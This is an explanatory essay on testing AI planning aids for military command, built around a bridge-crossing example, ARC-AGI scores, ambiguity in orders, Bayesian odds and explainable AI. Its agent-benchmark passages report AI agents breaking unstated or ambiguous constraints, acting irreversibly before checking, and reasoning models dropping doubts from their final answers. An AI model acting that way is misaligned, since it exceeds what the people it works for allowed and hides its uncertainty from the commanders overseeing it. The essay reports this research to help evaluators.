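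AI systems took about a year to reach high scores on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reported that the best competition entry had scored 24% and the best commercial model it had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original ARC, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

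ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the single puzzle with a small game that has no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score measures how efficiently the machine plays, not the share of games it wins. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level's score is the number of actions a capable first-time human player needed divided by the number the machine needed, then squared and capped at 1. A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%.

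Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can carry over between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The difference first drew attention in July, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With retained reasoning, its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that general settings open to every customer are fair but software built for the benchmark is not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's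 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the newer model's scores under both harnesses.

| Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with retained reasoning | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official leaderboard run, July 2026 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
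| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% was between an Adapter score and a Standard one, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Adapter, well above its best Standard result.

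Still, 62.7% under the Standard harness is a large increase from less than 1% six months earlier. Under the Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The claim that machines cannot form useful abstractions in a setting they have never seen is no longer plausible. Astra is also not the newest model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of model ability.

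It is less clear how unfamiliar these games are to the newest models. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what training data Anthropic used. OpenAI released Astra even later, so the same doubt applies to it.

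An earlier test with Duke University showed that success on one game may not carry over to another. Using a harness handwritten for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, so Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models for the rule as well as the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 ConceptARC test items. Team members then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit them.

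In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the code number of their colour, and deleted the first two. The code numbers were arbitrary, since the testers used them only to turn coloured grids into text. Gemini's rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Claude's rule picked the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers and happened to be right.

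With text input and access to programming tools, o3 answered 75.6% of the items correctly, slightly more than the 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is imperfect because the people saw pictures, with no code numbers to mislead them, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Beger and colleagues accept that people given the numbers might take some of the same shortcuts. But they are questioning whether a high score shows humanlike abstraction, and their examples are enough to undermine that inference.

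They also do not call an unintended rule incorrect. A commander has little reason to care whether a machine's rule is humanlike if it works in the next case, but a rule based on arbitrary code numbers will fail when somebody changes the codes.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the right rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but an intended rule 40% of the time. It often found the rule but misapplied it, for example because it got the grid size wrong. Headquarters staff who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the machine had misunderstood the problem when it had misread the image, and these faults need different repairs.

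All three models are now old, so the 27% is not an estimate of how Astra or its successors would perform. In the more recent *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids for the same rule. They tested only models with public weights, which are smaller than the leading commercial models. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but no model got all ten grids right on even 24% of the puzzles. If a model got 63% of grids right and its errors were random, it would get all ten right on about 1% of puzzles, so the models evidently found some of the rules. On many other puzzles, their approach worked for only some of the grids.

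The models were better at finding a centre or telling above from below than at counting, ordering, or judging whether things are the same. Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles, which grouped mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by concepts such as inside and outside. So the models did form stable abstractions, but not the ones the test was designed around. A planning system could similarly group "drive over a bridge" and "drive over a ford" together as movements, when the commander cares about which crossing is safe for the trucks.

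### From puzzles to command

ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games, like real tasks, involve novelty and ambiguity and require planning and adaptation. A model that does well in them has at least shown that it can form a hypothesis, test it and change course without instructions. That is a reason not to rule out machine advice in unfamiliar situations on principle.

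Command is very different from these puzzles, though, because the puzzle designers have already done much of the abstraction. Everything relevant is in the game, and the solver has to find the pattern in it. At the bridge, the load limit may be in an engineer's notebook that the machine has no access to, and the machine can't work it out by reasoning about the map.

The games also let a player learn by trial and error, wasting only a few actions, but the column cannot safely test a bridge's strength by driving onto it. ARC Prize says its games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In a game, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, whereas an armed group may respond differently to the second column because it watched the first.

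Astra's 99.9% score applies to the model together with its memory and tools, so a defence contractor that installs it with a different memory arrangement cannot assume the same result. The better result also came from the setup that outsiders can inspect less. Under the Standard harness, Astra kept its picture of the game in written notes, using a compact shorthand for where things were and what to do next. Under the Adapter, it also carried over reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. A headquarters may face the same choice between a machine that performs better and one whose picture of the situation its staff can read.

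### Checks on the picture

The easiest check is to change one decisive detail and see whether the recommendation changes. An evaluator can lower the load limit in the bridge's file from 40 tonnes to 5 and leave everything else the same. Crossing the bridge should then drop from the machine's first choice to its last. If the machine still recommends crossing, the load limit has no influence on the choice. If the file has no field for a load limit, the evaluator has found the fault without running the test. Officers should agree beforehand on what ought to happen, because some changes, such as raising the limit from 40 tonnes to 60, should make no difference.

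The evaluator should then change details that cannot matter, such as the bridge's name, its code number or the order of the units in the list, and check that the recommendation stays the same. Gemini's rule about colour codes would have failed this test. A machine that changes its recommendation whenever anything in the file changes would also fail, though it could pass the load-limit test by luck.

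One correct answer is weak evidence, so each decision should be tested in several versions. Following Mondorf and colleagues, an evaluator could write ten variants that depend on the same point but differ in roads, units and weather, then count the decisions for which the machine gets all ten right. A machine could average 63% and look usually reliable while handling few kinds of decision reliably across all their variants. Some variants should also be presented as a photograph or scanned map instead of text, because o3's accuracy fell so far with images.

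Labels also need checking against the ground. Suppose engineers inspect 17 randomly chosen bridges marked "passable" and find every one strong enough. If one in six or more of the bridges with that label were weak, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. It is therefore good evidence that the share of weak bridges is below one in six, the point at which the drone becomes a better choice than crossing. The inspection has to cover the kind of district where the label will be used, since bridges near a front may have taken damage that others have not.

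The Witness result suggests testing unfamiliar situations by combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, the machine may have handled medical columns and temporary bridges separately but never together. The evaluator should also include a few cases for which the machine has no basis, such as a type of bridge missing from its data, and check whether the display gives any sign of this. If the displayed confidence is as high in these cases as in ordinary ones, the commander cannot use it to tell them apart.

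When a recommendation is wrong, the machine's logs can help locate the error. In its study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding assistants compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. A staff could do the same with a past operation, though officers should read a sample of the logs themselves, since the assistant may also make mistakes.

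The commander can also test the machine's picture during the operation by having the machine predict what the next observation will show. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra had programming tools and wrote a small program to compare its predictions with what it then observed. Before the drone takes off, the commander can ask the machine what the drone should find if the bridge does carry trucks. Fresh, heavy tyre tracks on both banks would be a reasonable prediction. If the drone finds only footprints and bicycle tracks, the commander has a reason to send an engineer ahead of the first truck.

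## Finding what is ambiguous in orders, evidence and odds

A machine can have every relevant detail and still recommend the wrong action if it works from an order, a sensor report or a probability that people could reasonably read in more than one way. For example, it may have data on the bridge's load limit, the roads and the time of sunset, while nobody at the bridge knows what the superior meant by "secure".

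How to deal with ambiguity depends on where it lies. The superior can explain the order but doesn't know who is in the parked vehicles, which a drone can look at. If the evidence supports several probabilities and there is no time to collect more, the commander needs a way to choose an action without settling on a single probability.

### What "secure the bridge" could mean

In the column's order to "secure the bridge and reach the town before dark", "secure" might mean keeping the bridge open for others, or closing it to them so that nobody hostile can cross. If the parked vehicles carry families, the column would wave them through under the first reading and turn them back under the second. The US Army's tactics manual defines "secure" as preventing enemy action from damaging or destroying a place, but soldiers can protect a bridge either by guarding the traffic or by stopping it. The grammar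 is also ambiguous, because "before dark" may apply only to reaching the town or also to securing the bridge. If it applies to both, a guard party that arrives at midnight is too late.

Other gaps in the order are simpler, such as the time of sunset, which any almanac gives. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) separates this kind of gap from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has several readings, each of which gives a solvable problem, while an underspecified request has one reading but lacks a value needed to solve it.

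Most ambiguities in an order are harmless. "The town" could mean its centre or the clinic at its edge, but if the same road leads to both, the column can set off without asking. An ambiguity is worth the commander's time when it affects which actions are acceptable. "Secure" is ambiguous in this way because it could mean keeping the bridge open or closing it, and waving the parked vehicles across obeys the order only under the first reading.

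### Whether language models notice

In 2023 language models were poor at finding the different readings of an ambiguous sentence. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In the ambiguous pairs, the answer depends on the reading. "John and Anna are married", for example, implies that they are a couple only if it means they are married to each other. When GPT-4 was asked to write out the readings, human judges accepted its answers 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the readings in the dataset. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers: that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

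Later models often recognise ambiguity if someone tells them to look for it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models whether questions were ambiguous. Most of the models flagged roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also flagged many clear ones. When the same models were asked just to answer the questions, they almost always did, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further. A headquarters that gives its machine long files of doctrine and reports might therefore get fewer clarifying questions, although the study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

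Models that fail to flag ambiguity often seem to have detected it. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that a simple classifier could identify ambiguous sentences from a model's internal representations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models similarly register internally that a problem has no solution without flagging it. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful.

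Training a model to reason step by step can make it worse at declining to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two models trained for reasoning were 24% worse on average at declining to answer than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, so an officer who read only the answer would not see them. Adding an instruction on when to decline improved the results but did not fix the problem.

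A machine that does ask must also ask the right question. Each problem in QuestBench lacks one fact needed to solve it, and the model picks a question from a list. The best models of early 2025 chose correctly more than 90% of the time in school mathematics but less than half the time in logic puzzles and in planning how to restack blocks. Even on planning problems that the model could solve when given all the facts, the best score was 54%. So a machine that plans well from complete information may fail to identify which missing fact its plan depends on.

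These are old models, but tests from 2026 found similar results. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 up to ten turns with a simulated user, but the models still tried to answer in the first turn, often based on a wrong assumption. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information.

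The most relevant results come from tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, along with versions in which the goal, the background information or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and stayed within the intended constraints.

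| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal usually left the work unfinished, which a staff would notice. Unclear constraints are more dangerous because the agents finished nearly as often as before but broke the rules. The zero in the last row is somewhat unfair to the agents, since nobody had told them the rules they broke. But when the constraints were ambiguous rather than missing, the agents had some warning and could have asked. When instructions were unclear, agents asked for clarification in only about one run in ten in three of the harnesses, and about one in four in the fourth.

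Huang and colleagues never replied to these requests, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was usually counted as a failure. They estimate that full answers would have raised success with an ambiguous goal from 25.0% to 31.6%, so most of the loss from ambiguity would have remained. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models when instructions were complete but came fourth of five when they were not. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and a commander can't infer from its high scores on abstract games how it would treat an unclear order.

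### Checking how a machine reads an order

An evaluator should test the machine on pairs of orders. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that an agent should carry out one task and stop or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting, for example by cancelling a flight before finding out that they couldn't rebook it. For the column, one order could be "keep the bridge open to civilian traffic" and the other "secure the bridge". The machine should plan from the first and ask about the second before it moves anything.

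Telling a machine to ask more questions is a crude way to resolve ambiguity. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models that were only prompted to ask either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. It proposes training instead, with one reward for replies that make the right answer more probable and another for asking only when the query is ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, extra questions required more effort from the user without improving the result. A commander with two hours of daylight may have time for only one question, so the machine should ask the one whose answer would change the plan.

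During an operation, the machine can list the possible readings of an order, and the actions each allows, before it recommends anything. The AmbiEnt experiments suggest that this would help officers. People who saw only an ambiguous sentence disagreed about what followed from it, but when they were shown the possible readings, on average about 94% of them accepted all the true ones. They also accepted nearly half of the slightly altered paraphrases mixed in with them, so a list can lead people to accept readings that nobody intended. Two officers should therefore each write down their own reading before they see the machine's list. If their readings differ, the order is probably ambiguous, whatever the machine reports.

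If the superior doesn't answer the radio, the commander can look for a step that fits every plausible reading of the order. Sending the drone fits them all for the next hour, and the superior may have replied by then.

### One report, two stories

Evidence is ambiguous when the same report would be likely under more than one account of what is happening. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, gave an example at a conference in New Delhi in March 2026, The New Indian Express reported. He imagined a system that detects movement in an area where only enemy troops should be, identifies it as enemy troops and recommends a strike. The movement is actually civilians being evacuated through the area. Because the commander pauses to ask, "What does the system not know?", the strike does not happen.

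Bayes' rule shows where such a system goes wrong. For the vehicles at the bridge, it says:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if evacuees ÷ chance of the report if an armed group)

Suppose that evacuees and an armed group seem equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. A heat sensor then detects a dozen vehicles with cold engines. If both kinds of group park with their engines off equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, however sharp the image. Next, a camera shows luggage tied to the roofs. If 45% of evacuee groups look like that but only 5% of armed groups do, the fraction is 9 and the odds become 9 to 1, which is the 90% on the commander's screen.

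In Shinghal's example, the error is in the prior odds, which were set before the report. Someone assumed that only troops could be in the area, which set the odds of civilians at zero. New evidence multiplies those odds, so they stay at zero. More sensors would not help, because the system would count every new report of movement as troops. The commander needs an explanation that is missing from the machine's list, and a phone call to the district office about evacuations could supply it.

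People also settle on one explanation, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. The reused tracking number partly explains their mistake, but they also misread or misremembered what the ship's Aegis system showed. The airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, had taken off from an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, was flying towards the ship during its gun battle with Iranian boats, and did not answer radio warnings. All of this fitted an attacking fighter, but it also fitted an airliner on its usual route whose pilots did not realise the warnings were for them.

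The aircraft's altitude could have distinguished the two explanations, because an attacker would probably descend towards the ship and an airliner leaving the airport would climb. Aegis recorded a steady climb, but members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already expect an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. The display also made the climb harder to notice because it gave altitude as a number, so someone had to compare successive readings under fire to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

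The disaster counts against leaving ambiguous evidence to people on principle, since people gave a wrong account of the machine's correct data, but one case can't show how often people make this kind of mistake. The disaster also shows that a correct number on a screen is of little use if the crew has to do mental arithmetic to interpret it.

The check follows from the fraction in Bayes' rule. For each report, an officer should ask how likely it would be under each story, set aside the reports that fit all the stories equally well, and look for an observation that would differ between them. Someone, preferably a person who has not heard the favoured story, should then read that observation directly from the instrument. At the bridge, the commander cannot tell from cold engines who is in the vehicles. A call to the last village would be more useful, because people there would know whether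 families had left that morning.

An evaluator can test whether the machine points out conflicts in its evidence by giving it reports that disagree. In one AgentAbstain task, a document's own data gave its date as 2024, but the official register gave 2025. The correct response was to stop and report the conflict, but not every agent did.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The 90% chance of evacuees at the bridge assumes that 5% of armed groups carry luggage on their roofs. Suppose nobody has measured this share in this district, and figures from neighbouring districts range from 2.4% to 30%. Under Bayes' rule, 2.4% gives a 95% chance of evacuees and 30% gives 60%. The evidence is then consistent with any probability from 60% to 95%.

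Decision theorists call a choice risky if the probabilities are known and ambiguous if the evidence supports more than one set of probabilities. Military planners have long used a similar distinction. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, divide a commander's decisions into those made under certainty, risk (where the likelihoods are known) and uncertainty. They observe that computers help a good deal with the first two, but commanders most need help with the third.

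In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published the classic demonstration that people treat risk and ambiguity differently. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player can win $100 by drawing a ball of the right colour.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
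| B | Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| C | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring A to B means treating red as more likely than black. C and D both win on yellow, so preferring D to C means treating black as more likely. The choices are still easy to understand, because in each case the player takes the bet with known odds.

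In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described this behaviour with a rule called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker works out the average result of each action under every probability that the evidence supports, then chooses the action whose worst average is highest. In the urn example, this means choosing A over B, because their worst averages are 1/3 and 0, and D over C, because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3.

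Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions must behave as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is a preference for hedging. Bets on black and on yellow each have an unknown chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives exactly a 1/3 chance, whatever is in the urn. Someone who finds black and yellow equally attractive should like the coin toss at least as much as either. People who reject this condition have no reason to accept the rule.

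### The range at the bridge

At the bridge, the results are hours, so the worst average is the longest one. If p is the probability of evacuees, the score of an action is:

score = the largest value of [p × hours if evacuees + (1 − p) × hours if an armed group], for p from 0.60 to 0.95

Each average changes in a straight line as p changes, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range.

| Next action | Average hours at 90% | Average hours at 95% | Average hours at 60% |
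|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Send a drone first | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Take the north road | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

At the machine's estimate of 90%, crossing is fastest, and the machine recommends it. Over the whole range, the worst average is 6 hours for both crossing and the north road, and 4.6 hours for the drone, so the drone is the best choice under the maxmin rule. On average, the drone takes 0.4 hours longer than crossing if the machine's estimate is right, but 1.4 hours less if the true figure is 60%.

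Critics object that the rule is too cautious because it judges an action only by how it does at the bad end of the range. The objection is strongest when the column has no drone and the range runs from 59% to 95%. At 59%, crossing takes 6.1 hours on average, six minutes longer than the north road, so the rule selects the north road. But at 95%, crossing is 3.5 hours faster. A commander who widened the range with every new doubt would end up taking the north road each time, while patients in the town waited.

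One reply is that the rule is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it assumes the worst probability that the evidence supports, not the worst event that anyone can imagine. Even at 60%, the calculation treats evacuees as more likely than an armed group. Staff can then debate whether 60% is a reasonable lower end, using reports of, for example, how often armed groups in nearby districts have carried luggage.

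The drone is also the best choice under less cautious rules. If the commander scores each action by a weighted mixture of its best and worst averages, the drone comes out ahead whenever the worst average gets more than a third of the weight. Another rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much slower an action is than the best choice at the true probability. The maximum regret over the range is 1.4 hours for crossing, 0.7 for the drone and 3.5 for the north road.

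Without the drone, and with the range starting at 59%, the rules disagree. Under maxmin, the north road is better by six minutes, while under the regret rule, crossing is better. More calculation cannot settle which rule to use, because they reflect different attitudes to danger. Since the 12 hours counted for meeting an armed group partly represent the deaths of medics, a commander might reasonably favour caution at the bridge but not when choosing a route for spare tyres.

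### What a single percentage hides

A commander who saw only "90%" on the screen couldn't tell whether the machine had counted a thousand groups in this district or had guessed at how armed groups load their cars. Crossing is fastest only if the true figure is above about 83%. The count might put that figure between 88% and 92%, so crossing would be fastest anywhere in the range. The guess might put it between 60% and 95%, so crossing might not be fastest.

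A good overall record does not solve this. For example, the machine might put the chance of evacuees at 90% for every such sighting in seven districts with equal numbers of sightings. If the vehicles turn out to carry evacuees 95% of the time in six districts and 60% of the time in the seventh, the average is exactly 90%. The machine's record then looks perfect, although its figure is 5 points too low in six districts and dangerously high, by 30 points, in the seventh.

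Shinghal warned that even 90% accuracy leaves a 10% error rate that is "too dangerous to be allowed to operate automatically". The danger at the bridge is greater than this 10% if the column is in the seventh district, because the chance of an armed group there is 40%.

A better display would give the range, the assumption behind each end of it and the best action at each end. It might read, "95% if armed groups here rarely carry luggage, so cross; 60% if they often do, so send the drone." The commander would then know what to ask the intelligence officer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a step in this direction with agents that report several separate uncertainty signals alongside each action. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) suggests that under imperfect knowledge a set of near-optimal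 solutions may help more than a single "optimal" one. At 90%, crossing and sending the drone are only 24 minutes apart, so a display that shows only crossing omits most of what the commander has to decide.

One weakness of ranges is that somebody has to choose the ends. An analyst can make a range too wide to give any guidance for fear of blame, or make it narrow to please others. The staff should record each range and later check how often the observed share fell inside it.

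### An opponent who wants the wrong answer

Luggage on a roof is evidence of evacuees only as long as armed groups rarely carry it. Once a group learns that luggage earns a "civilian" label, it can tie on some suitcases within minutes. If armed groups come to carry luggage as often as evacuees do, the fraction in Bayes' rule falls from 9 down to 1, and the probability of evacuees drops from 90% to 50%. The machine will keep showing 90% until someone updates its data. The commander can't know whether this group has learned to add luggage, so a range that reflects this uncertainty now starts at 50% or lower.

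At 50%, crossing averages 7 hours, the drone 5 and the north road 6. The drone still has the lowest worst-case average, but this assumes it always identifies the vehicles correctly, and a group that disguises its vehicles for one camera may fool another. If the drone mistakes an armed group for evacuees, the column loses an hour and then meets the group, taking 13 hours in all. If a share m of armed groups fool the drone, its average at 50% is 5 + 3m hours, so the north road has the lower worst-case average once m exceeds one third.

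Deception can therefore weaken the evidence and the means of checking it at the same time, and a second sensor of the same kind adds little protection. The commander should ask how hard each reassuring sign would be for an enemy to fake. Suitcases are easy to supply, but it would be much harder to produce forty people whom the last village can name and whose relatives in the town are expecting them.

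## Getting reasons for the recommended action

The commander at the bridge has a recommendation to cross and an estimated 90% chance that the parked vehicles carry evacuees. Before accepting the recommendation, the commander needs reasons that somebody can check in the time left. Researchers have been trying to build military software that provides such reasons since at least the 1990s.

### Soldiers who answered questions

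In the early 2000s the U.S. Army began training infantry captains with a computer game called Full Spectrum Command. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how the captain commanded about 120 simulated soldiers in a copy of the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning. Afterwards the captain could replay the mission, click on any friendly soldier and pick a question from a menu. The answers covered the platoon's task and progress, how the platoon had split itself up, how many soldiers it had lost and how much ammunition it had left. The developers named this feature "Explainable AI", twelve years before the Pentagon launched a research programme under the same name.

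The game broke each order into smaller tasks and logged every step. For example, an order to clear a building became securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. To answer a question, the game looked up the platoon's state at the moment in question in the log and filled in a sentence template.

The menu had no "why" questions. A captain could not ask "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", because the program stored the order of the steps but no reason for it. To fix this, van Lent and colleagues suggested giving the program general principles of tactics and a planner that derived the steps from them. The behaviour and the explanation would then come from the same process, so they would have to match.

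Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the answers showed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. Removing them may have been sensible in a classroom, but a headquarters evaluating a planning system should want those answers because they help locate faults in the program.

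Debrief, an older program for simulated fighter pilots, came closer to answering "why". It restored the pilot program's state at a chosen moment, tested changes to it, and reported which details had been critical to the next decision. Full Spectrum Command did not run tests of this kind.

The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, and 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value. The results did not cover the explanations, so they don't show that the explanations helped anyone.

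### DARPA's programme

People had written down the tasks in Full Spectrum Command, but a neural network contains no such list, and by 2016 neural networks were doing much of the work that interested the Pentagon. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, launched a programme to produce learned models that users could understand, manage and trust to the right degree. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the motive was that learned systems promised large benefits in fields such as medicine and defence but could not explain their decisions to their users. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a portfolio of methods from which developers could choose a balance between performance and explainability.

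*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a review of research on trust, cites Adamson's observation that the programme assumed researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained. However, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by one of DARPA's own teams, reports that many agents trained by reinforcement learning seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. This is plausible, because if an agent has learned a sequence of moves that happens to win on one map, a commander would learn nothing about the next map from a true account of its choices.

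In the team's main user study, people played a small StarCraft II game, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behaviour. Players could choose when to use the helper, so they had good reason to learn its weaknesses. They formed what the team called "impressively wrong mental models" of it, and worked with it better once those models improved. If everyone went through the stages in that order, practice may account for part of the improvement. The team also concluded that developers have to tailor explanations closely to the situation, so a method built for image analysts is unlikely to suit a commander without changes.

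### What the commander has to know

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's director, David Gunning (2017), listed six questions that users ask a machine, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" A commander about to act can make these questions more specific.

The commander needs to know which alternative came second and by how much, because a recommendation that leads by a few minutes deserves less weight than one that leads by hours. The explanation should also include the assumption that the choice depends on most, so that the staff can check it first, and how far that assumption could change before another action became better. It should also list the information the machine lacks, such as a bridge's load limit.

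A long and accurate explanation can leave all of this out. For example, the machine could list every report it had processed that morning, and the commander would still not know whether to wait for the drone.

### Why cross rather than send the drone

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the machine chose one action rather than a named alternative. In the bridge example, the useful alternative is using the drone, which ranked second. The comparison starts with what crossing now would gain or lose in each case.

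| The vehicles carry | Cross now | Send a drone first | Effect of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees | 2 hours | 3 hours | Saves 1 hour |
| An armed group | 12 hours | 7 hours | Loses 5 hours |

Let p be the probability of evacuees. The average times are:

cross now: 2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p

send a drone first: 3p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 4p

Crossing is faster on average when 12 − 10p is less than 7 − 4p. Adding 10p to both sides and subtracting 7 gives 5 < 6p, so p must be greater than 5/6, or about 83%. The table gives the same threshold as odds. Crossing saves one hour if the group is evacuees and loses five if it is armed, so evacuees must be more than five times as likely as an armed group. The machine's 90% estimate makes them nine times as likely, and crossing is then 24 minutes faster on average.

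The contrastive answer is therefore, "Cross, because the chance of evacuees is 90%, and crossing is better than the drone whenever that chance is above 83%." The commander can then argue about whether the true chance is above 83%, without anyone having to defend the exact figure of 90%.

The same method works for any number in the calculation. The machine calculated the 90% from the luggage on the roofs, using the assumption that 45% of evacuee groups and 5% of armed groups carry luggage there. If 9% of armed groups do, the odds fall to 45 to 9, or exactly 5 to 1. The table gives the break-even point for each assumption with the others unchanged.

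| Assumption | Machine's figure | The drone becomes the faster choice if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of evacuees | 90% | Below 83% |
| Armed groups with luggage on the roof | 5% | Above 9% |
| Time the drone needs | 60 minutes | Below 36 minutes |
| Hours counted for crossing into an armed group | 12 | Above 16 |

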